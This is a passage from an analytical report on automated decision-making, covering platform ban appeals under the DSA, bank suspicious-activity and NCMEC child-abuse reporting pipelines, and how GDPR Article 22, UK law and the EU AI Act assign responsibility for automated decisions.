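### Why successful appeals are not an error rate

Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calls the share of complaints that lead platforms to reverse their decisions the closest available thing to a "self-graded error rate". Large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with published outcomes in the second half of 2025. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports a reversal rate of 30% across 165 million complaints in the first two years of the Digital Services Act.

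The success rate of appeals can differ greatly from the error rate of the original decisions, so neither figure means that platforms get 30% or 40% of their decisions wrong. Suppose Meta bans 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Sixty of the wrongly banned appeal, and so do 90 of the other 900. A perfect reviewer would restore 60 of the 150 accounts, or 40%, four times the true error rate of 10%. Now suppose the appeals go back to the system that imposed the bans, and it reverses only six. The success rate falls to 4%. The original bans are the same in both cases, but someone who mistook the success rate for the error rate would conclude that the platform with the worse appeals process made a tenth as many errors.

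The figures for Meta's bans in the EU show how much depends on who appeals:

| Bans, first half of 2025 | Accounts closed | Appeals per 100 bans | Appeals that succeeded | Restored per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, all reasons | 108.7 million | 3.5 | 23% | 0.8 |
| Instagram, all reasons | 43.7 million | 27 | 39% | 10.5 |
| Facebook, other reasons | 2.1 million | 40 | 31% | 12.5 |
| Instagram, other reasons | 6.4 million | 52 | 51% | 26 |

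The "other reasons" rows leave out fraud and "account integrity", a broad category that presumably contains most of the fake accounts. Few people who run fake accounts in bulk will appeal each ban, so these accounts lower the overall share of banned accounts that are restored. Among the remaining Instagram bans, Meta restored about one account for every four it closed. Some of the restored accounts may have been banned before 2025, so the ratios are approximate.

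Software alone imposed about half of those remaining Instagram bans, compared with 77% on Facebook. The bans that users most often got overturned therefore involved human reviewers more often than the rest. Reviewers may have received the harder cases, but the figures don't support the idea that wrongful bans come only from automation.

Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automatic actions that it later reverses, but warns that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". The rate for Facebook and Instagram combined was 4.1%. For ordinary posts in individual EU languages, it ranged from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese on Facebook, and from 6.1% for Spanish to 22.1% for Danish on Instagram. The combined rate is lower than the rate for any of these languages, probably because it includes the huge number of fake accounts that Meta closed.

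Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. In Maynard's figures, the retailer SHEIN reversed its decision in 93.5% of the complaints it ruled on, and YouTube did so in 9.6%. YouTube also suspended users 1.5 million times for making clearly unfounded complaints, so its low rate may partly reflect a large number of appeals without merit.

### Appeals to a similar system

An appeal corrects mistakes only if it brings new evidence or a different judgment. The Oversight Board concluded that appeals are not effective "if they run the same decision through the same automated process". Many commenters had told the Board that Meta rejected their appeals within moments. The Board wants Meta to let users explain themselves in writing and to have human reviewers prioritize borderline cases, especially bans for a single violation.

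In the first half of 2025, Meta's median time to decide an appeal from an account owner or someone who had posted content was 0.9 hours. That speed suggests software decides many of these appeals, but a well-staffed team could also respond within an hour. Using a different AI system for appeals would help less if both systems learned from the same decisions. Meta trains its AI on reviewers' past judgments, so a mistake that reviewers often made could affect both the original decision and the appeal.

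Software faults make the problem worse because a single fault affects many users. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled the company's false positives. *A Bug In Discord's Safety Systems Incorrectly Banned Accounts Since May* (Washenko, 2026) reports that a fault at the chat service Discord may have caused about 8,200 wrongful bans. An appeal that passed through the same faulty component would tend to confirm the mistake.

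Outside bodies could provide an independent check, but platforms rarely give them the evidence they need. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. Users asked this dispute body to review more than 14,000 account suspensions, of which over 5,000 were within its remit. It could judge fewer than 150 on their content, and overturned 35% of those. Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases, MyJoyOnline reports. The 35% is not an error rate, because it may have been affected by which content the platforms chose to supply. The Centre also excludes disputes about child sexual abuse material, the most serious accusation users face.

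When a platform sends nothing, Appeals Centre Europe normally decides for the user by default. These decisions made up 72% of its total, and they make the out-of-court process look far more favourable to users than it is. Users won 88% of the Centre's cases if default decisions count as wins, but 59% of those in which it could examine the content. Maynard found that users won 85.5% of decided out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, while the European Commission reported 52% for the first half. The Centre began accepting disputes about suspensions in June 2025, so a rise in default decisions probably explains much of the difference.

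Human review of every appeal against a ban would be expensive but possible. EU users made 15.7 million such appeals on the two platforms in six months. At five minutes per appeal, reviewing them all would take about 1,450 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only appeals against bans for reasons other than fraud and account integrity would take about 380. Five minutes may be too short for a difficult case, but even at 15 minutes per appeal, this smaller set would require only about 1,150 reviewers.

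### Whether the new tools make fewer mistakes

Constantin reports that Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts told the Times that the company's newer tools find 10% more violations than its human moderators do, with 13% fewer mistakes. Roberts also said that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If these figures are right, the newer tools are better than the moderators at both finding violations and avoiding mistakes, whereas a change of threshold alone would normally improve one and worsen the other.

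The second claim makes the first less relevant. If older software imposed the disputed bans, users need to know how the new tools compare with that software as well as with people, and whether the older tools are still banning anyone. An AI that is somewhat better than a person may also still be worse than the two working together. In the child exploitation example, a fallible reviewer removed 98% of the classifier's false flags.

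Meta has some broader evidence of improvement. It measures "precision", its term for positive predictive value, by having people label samples of the content it acted against. Social Media Today quotes figures for the third quarter of 2025 of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram in the middle of 2026. Instagram's gain looks substantial, but the figures combine decisions made by people, old tools and new tools.

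Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted in the third quarter of 2025. This figure counts the same mistakes as a share of all content instead of a share of removals. Meta removed less than 1% of all content, and roughly a tenth of those removals were wrong. At a rate of 0.1%, there would still be 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts.

A 13% difference could also depend on how Meta labels mistakes. At the end of 2025, its estimate of how much nudity people saw on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewers' training and workflow. If a change in labelling can raise one estimate by about half, a 13% difference between people and AI is hard to interpret unless Meta judges both by the same standard. Meta has also started using AI to help measure how much violating content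 remains. If this AI has the same weaknesses as the enforcement AI, the estimates could leave out violations that both miss.

To test the claim, Meta would have to publish how people, the older tools and the new ones performed on the same random sample of cases. The people labelling the sample should not know whether a person, an older tool or a new one made each decision. Meta would need to report false alarms and misses separately, because one can rise without the total number of mistakes rising. It would also need to report the total number of decisions, since a tool with a lower error rate can still ban more innocent people if Meta uses it on more accounts.

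The test would have to cover bans as well as posts. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes samples of content, which cannot show whether a hacker posted the content or whether a permanent ban was justified. A random sample of banned accounts, including those whose owners never appealed, would give a much better estimate of wrongful bans than any appeal statistic. Meta should also publish how often a person decided the appeal and how often that person disagreed with the software.

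The Oversight Board wants platforms to report how many accounts they close under each one-and-done rule and how many through strikes, by region and language. When the Board earlier asked for figures on account restrictions, Meta pointed to its EU reports, but those for the first half of 2025 list only fraud and account integrity as reasons for bans. According to Maynard, the newer EU template has fields for accuracy, precision and recall (another term for sensitivity) for each service and language. Even these figures could hide serious problems with a rare violation. Posts removed under the child exploitation and nudity rules were only 1.6% of Facebook's removals in the EU, so if half of them were mistakes, overall precision would fall by less than one percentage point.

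## Reports from banks and platforms to the police

Platforms that close an account over suspected child abuse images usually also report its owner to the authorities, and banks report customers whose payments look suspicious. In both cases, the company decides whom to report and the police do most of the work of checking whether the suspicion was right, but the company seldom learns what they found.

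### From a bank alert to an investigation

A bank's software raises an alert when a transaction looks unusual, for example when a customer makes several cash deposits just under $10,000. An analyst closes the alert or passes it on. If the bank still finds the activity suspicious, it files a suspicious activity report with the country's financial intelligence unit, the agency that collects such reports. In the United States, that unit is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Police forces, prosecutors and tax investigators search FinCEN's database and decide whether to open or extend a case.

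Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million of these reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). These figures leave out alerts that the banks' analysts closed without filing a report. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for the calendar year, with a little over half from banks, savings associations and credit unions. The periods differ by only three months, so the two totals presumably count different filings.

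FinCEN does not give the share of reports that led to an investigation, but some of its figures bear on the question:

| Fiscal year 2025 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports filed | 4.8 million |
| Reports naming people under investigation in five FBI programmes | 20,132 (0.4% of reports) |
| Federal tax-crime investigations that began with a bank filing | 11.7% |
| Federal tax-crime investigations whose main subject appeared in a bank filing | 88.6% |

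The 0.4% understates how many reports investigators use, because 464 agencies can search the database and the figure covers only part of one of them. The 88.6% probably overstates how well reports single out criminals. "Filings" here include the currency transaction reports that banks must file for any cash transaction above $10,000, and businesses filed 21.5 million of them that year. Many honest people who handle a lot of cash must appear in those reports, so the figure means little without a comparison to similar people who weren't investigated. The 11.7% is better evidence. Nearly nine in ten of those cases began with a suspicious activity report, so such reports started about one in ten tax-crime investigations.

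### From an image match to a police file

Platforms look for child abuse images with software that compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, and with classifiers that estimate whether a new picture shows abuse. An employee does not always look at the result before the platform reports it. US companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house that forwards them to police in the country where the suspected crime took place.

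NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, with 61.8 million images, videos and other files. The yearly total is a poor guide to how much abuse there is, because it also depends on how companies report and what the law requires. It fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies could now bundle reports about the same viral content, according to the campaign group Fight the New Drug. Reports of several kinds of exploitation then rose sharply in the first half of 2025. Our Rescue's *Children at Risk* (2025) says NCMEC attributes much of the rise to the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that widened what US companies must report.

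German figures also cover later stages of the process. The federal criminal police, the BKA, received 55,635 tips from NCMEC in 2020 and 205,728 in 2024. Its staff check whether a tip describes a crime under German law, try to link it to a particular place, and pass the case to the police there. The first two counts below come from *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a joint release by the interior ministry (BMI), the BKA and the federal commissioner on child sexual abuse (UBSKM). The third comes from heise online's *Sexual abuse*, which quotes the BKA's president, Holger Münch.

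| Germany, 2024 | Number | Per 100 tips |
|---|---|---|
| Tips from NCMEC | 205,728 | 100 |
| Criminally relevant under German law | 106,353 | 52 |
| Cases passed to state authorities | about 16,000 | 8 |
| Charges or convictions | no national figure | – |

The fall from 106,353 relevant tips to 16,000 cases could mean that most tips produced no case, or that each case combined several tips. Münch also said that 75% of leads currently identify a suspect. If that rate applies to the relevant tips, about 80,000 of them identified a suspect, and the average case would combine five of these. This seems plausible, since a person who shares illegal images will often trigger more than one report.

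### Irrelevant, unused and false reports

The 48% of tips that were not criminally relevant were not necessarily false alarms. American companies report under American law and their own rules, while the BKA applies German law. The software may have recognised a picture correctly even though possessing it is legal in Germany, or the tip may contain too little information to establish a crime. Like Michigan's reversal figures, the 48% is a share of flagged cases, not a false-positive rate.

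A relevant tip can also concern someone who did nothing blameworthy. The German government gives examples in its reply to a parliamentary question, *Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025). A phone may automatically save an illegal picture from a group chat, or parents may find one on their child's phone and forward it to warn other parents or the school. A 2024 change to the law again allowed prosecutors to drop such cases when guilt is slight and the public interest does not require prosecution.

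A report that nobody uses may still be accurate. It may describe real money laundering that no agency had the staff to pursue, or a small payment that becomes important only when its sender turns up in another case. Police may also use a report whose suspicion turns out to be wrong, as when a detective checks a payment that a bank reported and concludes that it was innocent.

### Why companies report when in doubt

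In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties on three businesses, including TD Bank, for breaking the law that requires financial institutions to keep records and report suspicious activity. A bank that reports an innocent customer is not fined, so when a compliance officer is unsure about a payment, reporting it is safer for the bank. This practice, called defensive reporting, leaves the police to resolve the doubt. US platforms have a similar incentive because the law requires them to report child abuse material they find.

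The economist Előd Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that more reports can carry less information, as in the fable where villagers learn to ignore a boy who raises false alarms. In the model, which Takáts had set out in a 2006 working paper, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction and receives either a strong or a weak sign of laundering. It then decides whether to pay a little more to file a report. The government agency sees only whether the bank filed a report, not the sign itself, because a short form does not convey everything the bank knows about its customer. If the agency later proves laundering in a transaction that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine.

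The agency chooses how hard to investigate each transaction. Write q for the probability of laundering, given whether the bank filed a report, B for the benefit to society of a successful prosecution, and k for how costly investigation is. An investigation that uncovers the truth with probability I costs k × I², so its expected net benefit is q × B × I − k × I². This is greatest when:

I = q × B / (2k)

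Effort is therefore proportional to suspicion, and reports help only if they separate more suspicious transactions from less suspicious ones.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 transactions are laundering, and the bank's sign is right 90% of the time for both laundering and legal transactions. Let B / (2k) equal 6. The bank sees a strong sign in 90 of the laundering transactions and 990 of the legal ones.

| | Bank reports only strong signs | Bank reports everything |
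|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,080 | 10,000 |
| Share of reports that are laundering | 8.3% | 1% |
| Chance that the agency uncovers the truth about a reported transaction | 50% | 6% |
| Transactions it resolves, reported or not | 600 | 600 |
| Launderers it prosecutes | 45 | 6 |

The agency resolves 600 transactions either way, but when the bank reports everything, the agency has to choose them at random. It then prosecutes six launderers, as many as it would with no reports. This comparison greatly overstates the advantage of selective reporting, because in the model it costs more to pursue a few transactions hard than many lightly, and here the agency spends about 7.5 times as much when the bank reports selectively. If it could spend only the smaller amount in both cases, it would prosecute about 16 launderers with selective reports, still nearly three times as many as without them.

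The size of the fine determines which column applies. Suppose that monitoring a transaction costs the bank $1 and filing a report costs $50. A transaction with a weak sign has a 0.11% chance of being laundering, and if the bank doesn't report it, the agency has a 0.67% chance of uncovering the truth about it. Multiplying the two gives the bank's chance of a fine, about 7.5 in a million. Once the fine exceeds $50 / 0.0000075, or roughly $6.6 million, filing a report is cheaper than taking that risk, so the bank reports every transaction. Below about $106,000, the bank would rather risk the fine than monitor anything, so only a fine between these two amounts produces useful reports.

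Takáts proposes lower fines or a fee for each report. In the example, a $50 fee would raise the upper limit to about $13.3 million and charge the bank for diluting the value of all the other reports. Takáts also finds that the fine should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The agency then investigates more, which already makes the bank more likely to be caught, so a higher fine would push it into reporting everything.

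### Whether useless reports hide useful ones

Takáts cites American evidence from the years around the Patriot Act of 2001, which strengthened the rules against money laundering. Fines and reports rose while laundering prosecutions fell, even though estimates of the amount laundered were stable. This fits the model, but prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the September 11 attacks.

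Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. These results can still fit Takáts's model, which predicts that pressure improves reporting until it becomes excessive, because Italian banks may have been below that point. Inspections also differ from fines for missed cases, because an inspector can criticise sloppy reports as well as missing ones.

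The harm from a useless report also depends on how the police use reports. American investigators mostly look things up in bank reports as needed. They ran 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal year 2025, and someone searching for a named suspect does not have to read the millions of reports about other people. An unnecessary report still takes up the bank's time and intrudes somewhat on the customer's privacy, but it barely slows the investigator down.

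In 2024, German police had about 560 NCMEC tips a day to check, and heise online describes the BKA's officials as already overwhelmed. Irrelevant tips take up time even after the first check. The BKA explained in *Ihr Antrag nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2021), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, that it had to submit each of them to a public prosecutor, who made the final decision to close the case. If that rule still applied in 2024, prosecutors received about 99,000 such files. Every useless tip in the queue can delay one that would lead to a child in danger, so Takáts's warning applies more directly here than to the bank reports he wrote it about.

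The model also leaves out the main argument for reporting generously, which is that weak reports can together be strong evidence. It has only one bank and one transaction, but several banks may each see a small part of the same scheme. If a bank is three times as likely to report a launderer as an honest customer, one report is weak evidence. Five such reports about the same person, from banks that judged independently, would raise the probability of laundering from 0.1% to about 20%. If all five banks reacted to the same newspaper article, the later reports would add almost nothing.

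The 37 successful prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's annual investigator awards in fiscal year 2025 drew on 16,172 filings from 1,414 institutions, or about 440 filings per case. These were showcase prosecutions, so an ordinary case will have used fewer. FinCEN also looks for patterns across many reports. Its *Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion*, an analysis of suspected human smuggling, describes recurring signs such as payments along migration routes and between people with no verifiable relationship. The analysis covered 67,540 filings, according to GRC Report's *FinCEN Says Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion*. Banks and other depository institutions submitted about 3% of the filings but accounted for about 61% of the money.

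Investigators value the reports highly. Guy Ficco, who heads the US tax agency's criminal investigators, calls bank filings "essential puzzle pieces" and says they are "often the first signal that something isn't right", according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. His first description fits the figures better, since only 11.7% of his agency's new investigations began with a filing.

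Tips about child abuse appear to start a much larger share of cases. Police in the German state of Thuringia opened 602 investigations in 2021 because of NCMEC tips, according to Thüringer Landtag's *Anzahl der in Thüringen verarbeiteten Hinweise* (2022). The state recorded 893 cases of child and youth pornography that year, so about two-thirds may have depended on the tips, if the two counts cover the same cases. A missed tip can also mean that someone continues to abuse a child. Police can reasonably accept many useless tips to prevent that, provided they have enough staff to reach the useful ones in time.

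### A father's photographs for a doctor

A report can harm the person reported long before anyone decides whether it was right. In 2022, The New York Times described the case of a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals. The parents sent the pictures to a doctor because a nurse had asked for them before a video appointment. The father's phone also copied them to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible abuse. A Google employee reviewed the pictures, and the company closed his account and reported him. He lost his emails, contacts, family photographs and phone number.

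The San Francisco police obtained warrants for his data, investigated him and concluded that no crime had taken place. He sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore his account, so the finding at the last stage of the pipeline did not change the decision made at the first.

The software was presumably right that the pictures showed a naked child. They were innocent because of the reason they were taken, which neither the software nor the employee could see in the image. The father could have explained it and the clinic's records would have confirmed it, but Google reported him without asking. Asking the family might have prevented the mistake, which a second employee looking at the same pictures would probably have made too.

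Reports from banks can also name the wrong people. Takáts mentions Bob Dole, a former US Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, whom a false report linked to money laundering. Someone less prominent might never learn of such a report.

### AI-related reports and their contents

NCMEC counted 4,700 reports related to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon AI Services submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and these "contained no actionable information". A later version of NCMEC's page, *Generative AI*, gives the 2025 total as more than 400,000, apparently because it leaves out Amazon's reports. AI-related reports therefore rose 22-fold or about sixfold in a year, depending on whether one counts the reports that police could not act on.

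Amazon's reports may well have been accurate, but even when an abuse image is genuine, the police need some indication of who possessed it or where the child is. The rest of the total includes more than 12,000 reports of abuse images that companies found in data for training AI, more than 7,000 about users who made or possessed AI-generated ones, and more than 30,000 about users who tried to make them from a file they uploaded. These call for quite different responses, so the police can learn little about their workload from a single count of "AI reports".

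The quality of reports has become a political issue in the United States. According to ThreatCluster's *NCMEC Reports Surge in Child Exploitation Linked to AI*, the Senate Judiciary Committee is investigating eight companies, including Meta and Roblox, that together filed about 17 million reports, many without details that investigators need. That would be about 80% of the reports NCMEC received in 2025. A duty to report does not by itself make a company collect those details, and fuller reports cost more to prepare.

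In Europe, the worry is that providers will stop sending reports. EU privacy law generally forbids them to search private messages, but a temporary exemption allowed them to search voluntarily for abuse images. The detectives' union BDK warned that there would be a gap in detection when the exemption ended on 3 April 2026. But the union also opposes compulsory scanning, which it considers too great an intrusion into private communication.

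### Who learns what became of a report

A company that never hears what happened to its reports cannot tell which were worth sending. It can count the reports it filed and the deadlines it met, which are also the easiest things for a regulator to check. Its software may then be trained on its analysts' past decisions to report, and so learn to flag the kinds of harmless payments they habitually reported.

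FinCEN has several ways of telling banks what investigators want. It describes FinCEN Exchange, a programme of meetings between banks and law enforcement, as one of the "critical feedback loops", and in 2025 it added series on drug cartels and on Iran. Police can also ask banks about named suspects. In fiscal year 2025 they sent 1,065 requests covering 6,883 suspects and received 64,259 positive responses. A search for people the police already suspect starts with a much higher base rate than a scan of all customers. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026) notes that FinCEN also emphasises deregulation, which it says has saved $10 billion, and better sharing of its data with law enforcement.

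A bank can learn to recognise a new laundering method from these meetings, but it also needs to know how its own reports turned out. FinCEN measures quality with a survey of about 1,400 people who search its database, 91% of whom found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN cautions that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. The survey also doesn't cover reports that no search brought up, because respondents judged only what they found.

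Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) wrote in 2021 that after passing a case to the states, it was not told whether they opened proceedings or how these ended. It also had no overview of how many tips came from automated filters and how many from people, so it could not have compared the two. Police statistics record a case when the police hand it to prosecutors, so they do not show how it ended. The government told parliament in October 2025 that the statistics on prosecutors and courts generally do not break down outcomes by offence. The government could not say how many child pornography cases prosecutors had dropped under the 2024 reform.

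In *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum* (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026), members of parliament from the opposition party AfD asked in September 2026 how many of the 106,353 relevant tips had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions. They also asked whether a person checks every automatic image match before a prosecution, and which AI tools the BKA uses to sort material it has not seen before. If the BKA uses software to sort its queue, it cannot properly check the sorting without knowing how earlier tips turned out.

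## Who the law treats as the decision-maker

When a program flags a case and a person signs the decision, somebody has to explain the result, correct it if it is wrong and answer for any harm. But the software's maker can say that the agency decides, the agency can say that its staff do, and the person who signed may have had six minutes to review the file. Most laws on automated decisions use a test of whether a human took part, though they differ in how much that person must contribute.

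### Many hands and moral crumple zones

In a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the underlying difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson rejected blaming the person at the top for everything, because that person may have known or controlled very little. He also rejected blaming the whole group, because that treats the people who objected to the harm the same as the people who caused it.

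He proposed judging each official separately. Officials are responsible if their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. They cannot plead ignorance of something they should have found out, or excuse themselves by arguing that someone else would have done the same. In Michigan, the result would depend partly on whether the head of policy objected to the automatic fraud rules, as he testified he did, and on when the director learned how often the findings were wrong.

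Serious harm can occur even if no individual did anything seriously wrong. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that an organisation can itself be responsible in such cases. If only individuals could be held responsible, people could arrange their organisation so that nobody was ever much to blame. HMRC's Child Benefit checks, which had no senior owner, show how such an arrangement can arise without anyone planning it.

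The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a nearly opposite outcome in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that designers, managers and operators share control of an automated system, but the law and the public still look for one person in control, so the blame falls on the nearest operator, who may have had little power over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open while a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

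Elish's evidence is a small number of well-known accidents, which cannot show how often operators take the blame unfairly. Some operators are also at fault. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Crash investigators found that Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross the road outside a crosswalk. The driver, the only person charged, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

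In the benefit cases, front-line staff mostly escaped blame. Michigan's courts held no individual liable, and in the Netherlands it was ministers who resigned. Elish's argument probably fits better where one named person signs each decision, as an asylum caseworker does.

### How a credit score became a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

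In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, made it harder to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting a person at the end of the process. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen*, concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her her data and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

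SCHUFA could explain the woman's score but said it had decided nothing, while the lender that had made the decision generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

The CJEU held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automatic, and its effect was significant because, according to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore counted as a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges wrote that treating the score as only preparation would leave a gap in people's legal protection.

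Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, as well as the lender, must now comply with Article 22. The agency can produce such scores only if one of the three exceptions applies, and it must give people meaningful information about the logic behind the scores.

Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the later stage uses it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the score in that case counted because of a factual finding that refusals were nearly automatic. In the bank example, the analyst passes on only 11% of the payments that the software flags, so the flag alone would hardly qualify. British visa officers refused about half of the red-rated visitors at Croydon, which is also far from "almost all". HMRC's flight match comes much closer, because in 2025 the authority suspended payments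 to every claimant it investigated, with little evidence beyond the match. The judgment does not bind British courts, but under its reasoning the match would arguably have been the decision to suspend.

A high rate of agreement does not prove reliance, though. A lender that examined every application thoroughly might still reject nearly everyone with a low score because the scores were accurate. The rule also makes the agency's legal position depend on how its customers use the score. The same score could count as a decision at one bank but not at another, and the agency may not know which bank relies on it more.

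Later rulings have extended both parts of the judgment. Two weeks after it was issued, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to a public employment service that wanted to sort jobseekers by their predicted chance of finding work. Advisers could change the result, but the court held that the prediction might still be an automated decision if it largely determined the outcome. The court overturned an earlier ruling in the service's favour.

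In February 2025, the EU court considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the agency had actually used her data. Handing over a formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

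### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

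Under the new wording, a person who clicks "approve" without looking does not count as meaningful human involvement. The wording does not specify how much time, information or authority the person needs. Ministers can make regulations that declare particular kinds of involvement meaningful or not, so what counts may change without a new Act.

The Act also loosened the rules on solely automated decisions, which were previously prohibited except in three situations. It generally allows them with safeguards and keeps tight restrictions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The safeguards must let people learn about the decision, respond to it, contest it and ask for human intervention. An organisation that can show meaningful human involvement avoids these duties, so it has a reason to present a cursory human check as meaningful.

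An asylum caseworker who reads only the AI summary of an interview is a difficult example. The caseworker may think hard about the claim and write a careful decision, but the software has selected which facts from the interview they see. The test concerns a person's involvement in "the taking of the decision", so it is easy to overlook how the evidence reached them.

It also applies only to decisions with significant effects. An agency can argue that choosing a claim for review is not such a decision, since the claimant may lose nothing. If that is right, the law does not require meaningful human involvement in the choice, even though the choice determines who faces scrutiny.

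### The EU AI Act's exemption for preparation

The EU's AI Act regulates systems as well as decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who receives public benefits, assessing creditworthiness and examining asylum claims. The entry on credit exempts software that detects financial fraud, so the bank's program would not be high-risk under that entry.

The Act covers only software that "infers" how to produce its output. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that some automated decision-making systems fall outside this definition. Michigan's if-then rules probably would too, although they produced some of the worst errors described in this report. Article 22 applies to any automated processing of personal data, whether or not the software infers.

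A system on the high-risk list can still escape the classification under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, summarises them:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

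The last condition could apply to the first stage of almost any pipeline, since sorting files is preparation for reading them. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the exemption does not cover profiling. A model that scores benefit claimants for fraud therefore remains high-risk even if a person reads every file it selects. Here the Act leads to much the same result as the SCHUFA ruling.

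The Commission's draft also tries to stop companies from splitting one system into harmless-looking parts. If several AI components together materially influence a decision, regulators should assess them as a whole. According to the law firm Freshfields, human involvement cannot by itself keep a system off the high-risk list under the draft, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. But the nature and degree of that involvement may still help a provider argue that its software does only preparatory work and is therefore exempt.

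The asylum summary tool would be a borderline case if an EU country used it. It gives no score and may not profile anyone, and condensing a transcript looks like a preparatory task. Yet an omission, such as the missing detention in the earlier example, could change the decision. Such a tool therefore probably counts as materially influencing the decision, but the wording leaves room for dispute. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

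Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but lawmakers refused and only simplified it, according to the law firm Cooley. Without registration, outsiders would have struggled to find out which systems had avoided the rules.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. Providers must design each system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is unusual in legislation. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Awareness of the bias may not be enough, since experienced radiologists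 often followed wrong suggestions in experiments. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

None of these duties applied to high-risk systems in December 2026. They were due to start in August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as benefits, credit and asylum | 2 December 2027 |
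| AI in regulated products, such as software that reads mammograms | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use by those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
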